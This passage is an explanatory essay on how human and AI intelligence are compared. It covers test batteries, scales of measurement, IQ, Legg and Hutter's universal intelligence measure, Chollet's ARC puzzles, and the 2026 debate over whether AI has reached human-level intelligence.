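# Comparing AI and human intelligence: how the choice of tasks decides the result

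## Test batteries, scales of measurement and kinds of difference

Researchers usually compare human and artificial intelligence by giving people and AI systems the same tasks and treating their scores as a sign of ability. Psychologists have tested people in this way for more than a century, and AI researchers have borrowed many of their ideas and some of their tests. Researchers disagree about how to interpret the scores, partly because AI systems do very well on some tasks and badly on others, in a pattern unfamiliar in people.

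Two events in November 2026 illustrate the pattern. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread. He had found it working with the company's model Claude, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In the same month *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models, including several versions of Claude, on elementary questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.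 The answer is four, and models from more than one company got it wrong.

A model that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis is far ahead of nearly everyone in its best work, but it may still be worse at counting mugs than an ordinary adult who could not follow a page of the proof. Whether the model is more intelligent than that adult depends on what "more intelligent" means. It could mean that the model's best work is better than the person's, that it succeeds at a larger share of tasks (which requires someone to choose the tasks), that it fails less often at things everyone needs to do, or that it learns to handle unfamiliar problems sooner.

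### Tasks, batteries and baselines

A task is a piece of work with a rule for marking it, such as the mug question or a game of chess. A task battery is a set of tasks whose scores testers read as a sign of ability. *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* (Hernández-Orallo) gives the example of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a battery for people. It has four groups of tests: verbal comprehension, perceptual reasoning, working memory and processing speed. Number series are also common in batteries. *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?* (Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid, 2015) gives the series 3, 7, 15, 31, 63. Each number is one more than twice the number before it, so the next is 127.

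An aggregate score is one number that testers make from many task scores by some rule. The usual rule is a weighted average,

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where each s is the score on one task, each w is the weight of that task, and the weights add up to 1. Nothing in the tasks fixes the weights. Even a plain average is a choice, because a battery with five arithmetic tests and one vision test then gives arithmetic five times the influence of vision.

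A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people under stated conditions. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each of 315 candidate questions with pen and paper, without calculators or web search, and the average score was 80.3%. The researchers then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four had solved, along with others that failed a quality check. The average on the remaining 136 questions was 90.8%. Both figures are human baselines for easy questions, but much of the increase comes from removing the questions that people most often got wrong. The models also answered three variants of each remaining question, and there is no human baseline for those variants.

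### Performance and ability

A score records how a person or system performed on particular tasks, on one occasion, under one marking rule. Testers infer ability from this performance. Hernández-Orallo treats abilities as latent variables, which nobody observes directly, and tests as the instruments for measuring them.

The inference from score to ability can go wrong in both directions. Someone who sits an exam with a fever performs below their ability, and a high score can come from something other than the ability the testers had in mind. Davis's *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence* gives the example of SNLI, a dataset of paired sentences. A program had to judge whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Programs did fairly well, and researchers took this as progress towards understanding text. Others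 then found that the second sentence alone was often enough to tell the answer. The workers who wrote those sentences had often produced a contradiction by adding a negation, so a program could score well without comparing the sentences.

Success at one task can also be a poor predictor of success at another. Hernández-Orallo points out that computers reached a superhuman level at chess in the late 1990s but needed about 20 more years to reach human level at Go, with a completely different approach. He therefore proposes evaluating AI systems by ability. He distinguishes skills, such as playing the guitar or solving differential equations, from abilities, which allow someone to acquire such skills.

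Psychologists also distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar kinds of problems, from crystallised intelligence, which is knowledge and skill already acquired. Finding the rule behind a strange set of figures requires mostly fluid intelligence, while explaining a rare word requires mostly crystallised intelligence. The distinction is harder to apply to an AI system, because a puzzle that is new to nearly every person may resemble thousands in the system's training data. The same item then tests fluid intelligence in the person and crystallised intelligence in the system. People can practise for tests too, but Besold and colleagues note that practice raises human scores only to a limited extent, whereas programmers can build a system solely to do well on intelligence tests.

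### Four kinds of scale

Even if the inference from score to ability is sound, it is still unclear what the number means, and whether one may add it, average it or say that it is twice another. The psychologist S. S. Stevens took up this problem after a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had argued for years over whether human sensation could be measured, without reaching agreement. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) thought the dispute was really about the word "measurement". He defined it broadly, as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and classified scales by which changes to the numbers lose no information about the things.

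| Scale | Everyday example | Changes that lose no information | Statements that make sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football shirts | Any swap of labels, so long as each thing keeps its own | Same or different |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals, from 1 (softest) to 10 | Any change that keeps the order | More or less |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | This gap equals that gap |
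| Ratio | Length in metres, temperature in kelvin | Multiplying by a positive number | Twice as much; none |

Temperature best shows why the last two rows differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary and does not mark an absence of temperature. In Fahrenheit the same readings are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6. In kelvin, which has a true zero, they are about 333 and 303, so the hotter object's temperature is about 10% higher.

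Ordinal scales carry even less information, and averages can mislead on them. Suppose a system scores 0 and 9 on two tasks and a person scores 4 on both. The system has the higher average, 4.5 against 4. But if the scores show only order, their square roots are equally valid, because they keep the same order on both tasks. The system then scores 0 and 3, the person scores 2 on both, and the person has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. Stevens held that most of the scales psychologists widely used were ordinal and that, strictly, nobody should compute means on them. He did not want to ban the practice, because it often led to useful results, but he urged caution about the conclusions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars generally accepted his four types of scale but went on to dispute their wider implications.

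### What an IQ score is

The intelligence quotient, or IQ, is the best-known aggregate score for people. Test makers give a battery to a large sample, the norm group, and look at how the raw scores spread. They then turn each person's raw score into a position relative to that group, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. In symbols,

IQ = 100 + 15z,

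where z is the number of standard deviations by which the person stands above or below the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, someone with an IQ of 120 did better than about 91 in every 100 people in the norm group, and someone with an IQ of 100 did better than half of them. IQ is in effect a rank among people, converted to a number.

The average of 100 and standard deviation of 15 on IQ tests are conventions, so an IQ of 120 is not "20% more" than an IQ of 100. If the test makers had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would have scores of 633 and 500, and the gap would look like 27%, though neither person's intelligence would have changed. By Stevens's rule, IQ cannot be a ratio scale, because a constant can be freely added to every score.

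An IQ of 0 likewise marks a position relative to other people, not an absence of intelligence. It lies six and two-thirds standard deviations below the average, where a bell curve would put fewer than one person in ten billion. Stevens saw no need to define zero intelligence, because the amount of a human attribute that psychologists measure is usually large compared with the differences between people. Besold and colleagues regard IQ as ordinal, which would mean that even the step from 100 to 110 need not equal the step from 110 to 120.

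Machines add a further difficulty because they have no norm group. Besold and colleagues call the idea of an "average" machine ridiculous. Testers can place a machine's score among human scores, but it is unclear what an IQ of 20 or 524 would mean for a machine. The claim that an AI system has twice a person's intelligence, or none, requires a scale with a true zero if it is about an amount. IQ is not such a scale, though researchers have tried to construct one.

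### Differences of amount and differences of kind

Two systems differ quantitatively when they have different amounts of the same ability, as a fast and a slow reader do. They differ qualitatively, or in kind, when one has an ability or mechanism that the other lacks. A bat that steers by echo and a bird that steers by sight differ in kind even if they fly equally well. Establishing that a system lacks an ability does not always require measuring that ability. For example, nobody needs a scale of smell to know that a pocket calculator cannot smell.

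An apparent difference in kind may turn out to be a difference in amount once somebody understands the mechanism. Aristotle classed hotness as a quality, like justice and paleness, and distinguished it from quantities such as numbers and lines. Nineteenth-century physicists later tied differences in temperature to differences in motion, which they could measure.

The miscounted mugs could be an example of either. A model with no procedure for counting objects in a picture would differ in kind from a person who has one. But Kelly and colleagues used another AI model to sort the wrong answers, and they report that 173 of 303 counting errors were near misses, off by one or wrong in a single element. That pattern fits an unreliable ability better than a missing one, although it does not show that the models count as people do.

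### Tests made to tell people apart

Most available tests come from psychology and education, where they are designed to measure differences between people. Test makers leave out questions that every adult answers correctly, because these don't reveal any differences, so whatever all adults have in common goes untested. Davis argues that, for this reason, a good result can fairly show that a person knows the material but is not reliable evidence that an AI system does. Writing when GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was a leading example, he suggested that a program might be able to answer a school exam question about what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, but be unable to say whether one can fold a watermelon.

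AI systems have improved greatly since, but different tasks are still hard for people and for models. In Kelly and colleagues' study, the human raters were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the models' weakest tasks, but people found them easy. Human tests can also mislead when applied to machines. Reaction time differs between people and correlates with their intelligence, but Besold and colleagues consider it meaningless for machines. Hernández-Orallo adds that one human ability may cover two quite different things only because they occur together in humans.

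Some researchers use human tests to measure machine intelligence. Psychometric AI, a research programme that Bringsjord and Schimanski set out in 2003, counts a system as intelligent if and only if it does well on all established, validated tests of intelligence and mental ability. Requiring all of them gives some protection against programs built for a single test. In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to have their systems sit IQ tests, including, at the harder level, tests that the programmers had not seen. Besold and colleagues discuss both proposals and seriously doubt that passing such tests is either necessary or sufficient for machine intelligence. They would still use the tests, because a system's failures show what it lacks, and a pass by an unintelligent program reveals a fault in the test.

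### Three views and what divides them

Some people think humans and AI systems can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, with a system below, level with or above a person. Others deny that AI systems have any intelligence, whatever they score. A third group thinks that intelligence has many dimensions, that proving theorems and counting mugs may belong to different dimensions, and that no single ranking exists.

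The disagreement is about four questions. The first is whether a system that leads on one battery still leads when the tasks, their weights or the test conditions change. The second is whether one common ability, which psychologists call the general factor, underlies the scores on different tasks. The third is whether a person and a system with the same score have the same ability. The fourth is whether a system that scores zero lacks the ability altogether, or whether the test was too hard or the marking too strict to detect the little it has.

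## The view that humans and AI systems sit on one scale of intelligence

People rank minds without agreeing on a list of tasks. Most would call a chimpanzee more intelligent than a mouse and an adult more intelligent than a toddler, and learning that mice have a keen sense of smell would not change their minds. Supporters of a single scale think these judgements reflect something real that machines can also have more or less of. They accept that the everyday ranking is rough. Legg and Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that a young child adapts quickly but makes mistakes an adult would avoid, so which of them ranks higher depends partly on how much time each has to master a task.

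A rough ranking can be refined into a precise one. Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that scientists replace vague everyday words with more precise ones and should judge the replacements by their usefulness. Zoologists, for example, narrowed the meaning of "fish", which once included whales and seals. Chen wants "more intelligent" to mean the same thing when comparing two AI systems as when comparing two people. He examines six definitions and settles on the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) also proposes a single metric, on the grounds that intelligence is computation and computation can be measured.

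### From narrow AI to superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom relies on the everyday notion of intelligence. In the AI Podcast's *Nick Bostrom*, he declined to dwell on definitions and mentioned some combination of solving complex problems, learning from experience, planning and reasoning. In a 2015 talk, which Haas (2015) quotes in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he described a line on which AI starts at zero intelligence. After many years of work it reaches the level of a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then a "village idiot", and moments later it passes the physicist Ed Witten. He thought that the dullest and cleverest people, who are usually seen as far apart, are close together on this line. That claim requires a scale that measures the distances between levels of intelligence as well as their order, and Bostrom did not give one in the talk.

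The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a similar line in 2005, in passages that *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes to argue against it. Kurzweil's "narrow AI" performs one useful function that used to require human intelligence, often better than people do. It comes below people on the line because it can do little else, but he expected it to become steadily less narrow until it was as flexible as a person. He sometimes compared machines with people by computing capacity, and predicted that in the 2040s each year's new computers would have a billion times the power of all human intelligence today, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. "A billion times" makes sense for computing capacity, which has equal units and a true zero. But Kurzweil also wrote that hardware was necessary but not sufficient, so capacity alone does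 not measure intelligence.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom placed the AI systems of the time far below the human baseline on any reasonable measure of general ability. He imagined a later system matching that baseline, then matching all of humanity combined, and finally far exceeding both. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

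On a single scale of intelligence, placing a system far above humans is easier to defend than placing it at human level. One system dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on some. Its average score is then at least as high, however the tasks are weighted. Bostrom's superintelligence comes close to dominating people, so its place above them hardly depends on which tasks are tested. But if a system is far better than people at proofs and worse at counting mugs, when it reaches "human level" depends on how much each task counts.

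### Legg and Hutter's measure

Shane Legg, then at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, and Marcus Hutter, then at the Australian National University, tried to define the single scale mathematically. They collected definitions of intelligence by psychologists and other experts and used them to describe intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a dog or a program. An environment is whatever the agent acts in, such as a maze or a game of chess. Each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Rewards replace instructions because some agents, such as dogs, can't understand a goal explained in words. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent chooses "up" or "down" each turn and earns a reward only when its choice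 differs from the previous one. An agent that alternates earns every available reward, while one that chooses at random earns half as much on average.

The formula combines the agent's results in all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ (upsilon) is the "universal intelligence" of the agent π. The sign Σ means adding up one term for every environment μ that a computer could simulate, including those with an element of chance, provided that the total reward in each one never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in the environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.

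The remaining factor, 2^(−K(μ)), is the weight of the environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it, so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop, but a typical random string of the same length has no short program.

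Suppose one environment has a complexity of 3 bits and another has 10, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns the full reward in the 10-bit environment and nothing in the other scores about 0.001 in total, while an agent that earns half the reward in the 3-bit environment and nothing in the other scores about 0.06.

For the same reason, Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has a very low Υ. Legg and Hutter put it below a simple learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. The program would be hopeless at chess, but it can exploit regularities in many environments. Versions that remember two turns, or plan for the next two rewards, score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward, has the highest score. Nobody can build AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K in every case.

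Unlike IQ, Υ does not require a norm group, because an agent's score does not depend on how others perform. The lowest possible score is 0, for an agent that never earns any reward. However, 0 is an awkward definition of "no intelligence". An agent that acts at random scores above 0, because some environments give rewards whatever the agent does.

### How far the measure is independent of humans

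The designers of an ordinary test battery decide which problems to include and how much each counts, and their choices reflect their culture and what they value in people. Legg and Hutter held that their measure avoids this. It covers every computable environment, weights them using the theory of computation, and requires no assumptions about an agent's senses, body or inner workings. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) observes that an AI system could be radically unlike a person and still have a place on such a scale, but it also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, rejects a single scale for people and machines.

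The length of the shortest program depends on the "reference machine" that runs it, much as the length of a text depends on its language. Switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other, so each weight changes by at most a fixed factor. This can still reverse the order of two agents, and Legg and Hutter acknowledged that they knew of no elegant way to choose one machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, but later researchers proved that it can be large.

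Legg and Hutter also did not know where people would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the senses, and they wondered whether a person's Υ was really so high compared with that of some learning algorithms. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has called brains "extremely general". Researchers including Yann LeCun disagree and say that the brain covers only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems, as The Decoder reports in *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. On Legg and Hutter's measure, this fraction matters less than it might seem, because simpler environments count for more. Someone who did well in the simplest environments could have a high score while failing in nearly all the rest.

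### The extra weight on simple environments

That result depends on the weights, which the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) reject in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. They welcome the idea of judging intelligence by decisions made in a wide range of environments, but they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be the real ones. People disagree about what "simple" means, and scientists find simple and complex things side by side, such as particles and the galaxies they make up, or individuals and the nations they form. Machine learning researchers have practical reasons to prefer simple models, which take less computation and often predict new data better, but those reasons do not require the world itself to be simple.

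Dominitz and Manski prefer to start from decision theory. A decision maker has a set of possible actions and a set of possible states of the world, and does not know which state is true. Nearly everyone agrees on discarding an action if another dominates it, meaning that the other does at least as well in every state and better in some. There is no single best way to choose among the remaining actions, only reasonable ways. Anyone who compared agents by the same standard could rank one above another only if it dominated the other, and would leave many pairs unranked. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran makes a related point in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He finds it implausible that anything could be a universal intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense unless there is an objectively correct probability distribution over problems.

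The best answer to these critics is that equal weights are impossible. There are infinitely many environments, as Legg and Hutter note, and giving them all the same positive weight would make the total infinite. If the weights add up to 1, at most a million environments can have a weight of one in a million or more, and any environment more complex than all of these must weigh less. Any workable set of weights therefore gives little to each very complex environment.

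This answer does not justify halving the weight for each extra bit, or show how to weight the environments that people and AI systems actually meet. A tester could give any weights to a thousand of those environments and let the weights shrink only across the rest.

Legg and Hutter have another defence, which does not depend on the world being simple. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct. Legg and Hutter therefore treat a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence, and the weights reward agents for having it. Dominitz and Manski would dispute that too, since they see no need to pick one hypothesis when several fit the evidence and a scientist could report what each predicts.

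### The argument that AI has already reached human level

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argue that current AI systems already have general intelligence (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They use an informal definition rather than a score, under which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary but think that some cases are clear, since people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not. They want to judge AI systems the way we already judge other people, by their conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads.

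They sort the evidence into three tiers, as Erika Johnson explains in an article for the University of California. The lowest includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They argue that the best language models have met the first two, and that general intelligence does not require the third because hardly any human meets it.

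Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus use different criteria for general intelligence in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of a reply that *Nature* published as *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026). They look for reliable performance in unfamiliar situations, persistent goals, reasoning over long stretches, and the ability to work without people who set up the task and correct the errors. They cite Legg and Hutter's definition in support. Both sides thus tie general intelligence to a wide range of tasks, but they disagree about whether benchmarks sample that range fairly. The critics say that benchmarks isolate narrow skills and that companies train systems on the benchmarks themselves or on similar material.

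Some of the evidence that Quattrociocchi and colleagues use is out of date. To show that AI can do only a small part of most jobs, they cite analyses from 2023, which predate the systems in dispute. They also discount AI proofs of open mathematical problems, partly on the grounds that some of these problems had stayed open because they were obscure. That objection does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved with Claude in November 2026, as Williams reported. Their point about sampling still holds, because a great proof does not show that a system can run an errand in an unfamiliar town.

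Most people would fail the expert tier, since few have won an olympiad medal and fewer still can solve PhD-level problems in several fields. They would do better on the critics' tests, because an ordinary adult keeps goals for years and can usually cope with a new job or a missed train. But someone with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, might be unable to carry out a long project. In the comments on Daily Nous, David Duffy likens language models to people with neurological deficits of this kind, which he says do not rule out general intelligence. Freedom from systematic error would be an even harder test for people. Chen and colleagues observe that people have false memories and cognitive biases and often assert them with confidence.

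The definition of general intelligence in the *Nature* article also has a problem. When critics object that AI systems have no bodies, Chen and colleagues reply that a disembodied alien communicating by radio could be intelligent. The philosopher Daniel Story, also writing on Daily Nous, agrees but argues that the alien would still lack general intelligence as they define it, because controlling a body is among the core cognitive abilities of humans. Leaving out movement raises the AI system's standing by changing the list of tasks.

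The pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci thinks no list of tasks would be enough to show that an AI system is intelligent. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that engineers know how language models work, which is by statistically optimising their predictions of the next piece of text, and that this explains the models' behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. He would want to see behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain. People might also fail that test if neuroscientists ever explained the brain completely, but Vannacci does not apply it to them because he thinks the concept of intelligence comes from the human case.

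## The view that AI systems have no intelligence at all

Vannacci is one of many people who deny that AI systems are intelligent, however well they perform. Some of them speak of "zero intelligence", which can mean four things. It can mean that a system scored zero on a particular test, or that it completely lacks one ability, such as fluid intelligence. It can also mean that the system lacks the mechanism that makes behaviour intelligent and gets its good results some other way. Or it can mean that the word "intelligent" does not apply to the system, just as it does not apply to a library.

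Different claims that AI systems have no intelligence call for different evidence. A higher score refutes the claim that a system scores zero on a test, and it may also show that the system has the ability the test measures. People who think the system works by the wrong mechanism will want to know how it got the score. The score will not matter to someone who compares the system to a library, because IQ does not apply to libraries.

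### Why great skill may not show intelligence

The software engineer François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a system can beat every human at a task and still have little intelligence. People have to learn chess, and they do so using abilities that would serve for many other things, so playing it well is a sign of intelligence in a person. Deep Blue's play is not such a sign, because IBM's engineers worked out how to play and the program carries out their solution. Chollet credits the engineers with the intelligence and thinks such a program has no more of it than the paper on which someone writes a proof.

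Programs that learn from data can have the same fault. Chollet describes a table that stores situations from a video game, each with a good action. In a new situation, the program takes the action stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data, it will play the game superbly, but it can hardly cope with anything unlike that data. Chollet says the developers "buy" the skill with data. His real example is OpenAI Five, which practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found, within days, reliable ways to win.

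Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". To judge this efficiency, a tester has to account for three things. Priors are what the system knows before it starts, whether from evolution or an engineer. Experience is the practice or data it receives. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test situations differ from those it has practised on.

In the formal version, a system meets a series of training situations, responds to each, receives feedback and updates itself. It produces what Chollet calls a skill program, a frozen copy of what it can do at the task so far. After training, the skill program has to handle new situations. In outline, each task then contributes this amount to the system's intelligence:

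skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at the same task, each starting with 1 unit of relevant knowledge. One needs 9 units of experience and the other needs 999. The formula divides by 10 for the quick learner and by 1,000 for the slow one, so the slow learner gets a hundredth of the quick learner's credit. The credit falls to zero only if a system acquires no skill, or if its training covers the test so completely that it has nothing left to generalise.

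Chollet's 2019 definition gives little support to the idea that AI systems have no intelligence at all. He wrote that general intelligence is a spectrum, not something a system either has or lacks. He also disagreed with Legg and Hutter's proposal to measure every agent on one absolute scale. He thought testers should choose a range of tasks that matter to people and compare AI systems with humans on them.

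### What the ARC puzzles ask

Chollet published his definition with a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. A puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule, such as "objects fall down", turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule from these examples, apply it to a new grid and fill in the result cell by cell. The grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours.

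The puzzles require no language or facts about the world. They rely on what Chollet takes to be inborn human knowledge, such as that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, and that small groups can be counted. Every puzzle is different, so memorising old ones should not help. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles, which the organisers kept back for competitions.

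ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules. Some puzzles combine several rules, and in others each step depends on the result of the one before. In one puzzle, the solver has to crop the picture to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit them into holes of the same shape. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 30 seconds for a puzzle from the original set and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025) tested candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public and dropped those that fewer than two people could solve. They report that people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted.

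The scores of OpenAI's models rose as follows:

| Date | System | Puzzles | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 0% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 5% |
| December 2024 | o3 preview | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% |
| December 2024 | o3 preview with 172 times the computing | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% |
| May 2025 | o3 as released, medium setting | ARC-AGI-1 | 53% |
| May 2025 | o3 as released, medium setting | ARC-AGI-2 | 3% |
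| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% |

The two earliest figures come from a statement by Chollet that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his blog. The preview scores come from *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a report by ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests. The latest score comes from ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

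The released version of OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on the easier puzzles and 3% on the harder ones in ARC-AGI-2. The often-quoted 87.5% came from a different version, which ARC Prize had tested in December, as OpenAI confirmed. Chollet and colleagues do not treat scores below 5% on ARC-AGI-2 as meaningful, because chance matches and crude rules of thumb can produce them, so o3's score was in effect zero. Eighteen months later, another OpenAI model solved nearly all the harder puzzles.

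### Whether o3 went from none to some

In January 2025 Chollet said of the December result that failing ARC-AGI-1 showed a "near-total inability to adapt" to unfamiliar situations, while passing it showed "non-zero fluid intelligence". He added that a pass revealed little about how intelligent the system was or how close it was to people. Less than a year earlier, in another statement Willison reproduces, he had described language models as working by memorisation and interpolation. On this account, o3 had gone from no fluid intelligence to some.

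Critics objected that zero was the wrong starting point. An image classifier that still recognises a dog in a party hat has generalised a little, and so has a language model that writes a sensible sentence nobody has written before. Chollet's own 2019 paper supports them, since he wrote that even his lookup table had "trace amounts of generalization power" and placed the deep learning systems of the time in the same category. His phrase "near-total inability" also allows for a little ability. If intelligence is a spectrum, saying that GPT-3 had very little fluid intelligence and o3 had much more is more natural.

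A program can also score well above zero on ARC without anything most people would call fluid intelligence. In 2020, the winner of the first ARC competition scored 20% and GPT-3 scored 0%, but few people would conclude that the winning program had more fluid intelligence. The successful entries that year mostly used brute force, trying huge numbers of possible rules until one fitted the examples. Together they solved 49% of the private puzzles.

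Chollet suspected that o3 searched too, but with more guidance, exploring many possible chains of reasoning while a language model steered it towards the promising ones. Chollet and colleagues estimate that the preview cost $200 per puzzle at the lower setting and $20,000 at the higher one. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. But the outline of Chollet's formula divides by knowledge and experience, not computing, so a search that uses a lot of computing can still count as intelligent if it starts from a few examples. O3's practice does count against it, since OpenAI had trained the preview on the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles.

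The 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 is harder to attribute to brute force. Chollet and colleagues designed the newer puzzles to resist it, and the 2020 winner scored only 1.6% on them. A system could still find the right grid without learning the rule in a form it can reuse. *PotARCin* (2026) tests this on ARC-AGI-1 by checking whether models can apply a rule to closely related cases. But anyone who still holds that the best AI systems have no fluid intelligence needs another explanation for how they correctly worked out thousands of coloured cells from a few examples.

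### The argument from slow learning

Other sceptics accept the scores but deny that they come from intelligence. Many of them point to how slowly AI systems learn. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program, became as good as the best players of the strategy game StarCraft II by first learning to imitate human games and then playing against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A professional who had played for 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have 23 years of playing time, so AlphaStar needed about 2,600 times as much.

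The sceptics conclude that such a system has a fixed set of skills. They argue that in a changing world, having more skills does not make up for being unable to learn quickly. StarCraft players invent new tactics, and a person who faces one can adjust within a few games, whereas AlphaStar did not keep learning as it played. If an AI system needs thousands of times more examples than a person, it will not master work for which few examples exist, such as psychotherapy or private negotiations.

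The argument is not enough to show that AI systems have no intelligence. Under Chollet's formula, a system that learns 2,600 times more slowly than a person scores much lower, but still above zero. The comparison also leaves out priors. A person comes to StarCraft already knowing, from evolution and childhood, what a map is and why an enemy might hide, while AlphaStar had to learn everything from the game.

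A fairer test would compare how quickly people and AI systems learn something new after their general education or training. ARC-AGI-2 does this by giving both the same few examples. Models have also done well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of its levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. AI systems still need far more data than people for their initial training, but once trained, the best of them, unlike AlphaStar, can learn some new tasks as quickly as people do.

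### Artificial achievement

Psychologists also separate intelligence from skill. In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) define intelligence as the "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully", which people do by perceiving and thinking and AI systems do by running algorithms. The goal has to be new to whoever is pursuing it. They therefore distinguish intelligence from achievement, such as passing a bar exam after studying for it, and from expertise, such as mastering a field through long practice.

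Practice can greatly raise a score without raising the ability behind it. Most adults can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Gignac and Szodorai describe two students who reached 68 and 82 digits after about 250 hours of training. In other experiments, people who trained their memory for digits did not get better at remembering letters. Scores can also rise when people simply retake a test. Volunteers took Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a 36-question test of abstract reasoning, three times and got about two more questions right with each repeat. Later studies traced such gains to familiarity and better test-taking strategies, and found no improvement in reasoning.

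AI developers go much further than these volunteers. Gignac and Szodorai report that researchers routinely train models on the same kind of matrix problems that appear in the test, and that one review considered the standard version's 60 questions too few for training. Test questions can also leak into a language model's training text by accident. The two psychologists concluded that AI systems had shown "artificial achievement", and perhaps artificial expertise, but that the evidence for artificial intelligence was doubtful. This is more cautious than claiming that the systems have no intelligence, since it means only that a high score on familiar material doesn't show how much they have.

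They also fault Chollet for equating intelligence with the ability to learn, which psychologists count as one ability among many. Judging which of two lines is longer requires almost no learning, yet people who do it faster tend to be better at complex tasks. A system could therefore learn slowly and still be intelligent in other ways.

### New ideas and the mathematics of 2026

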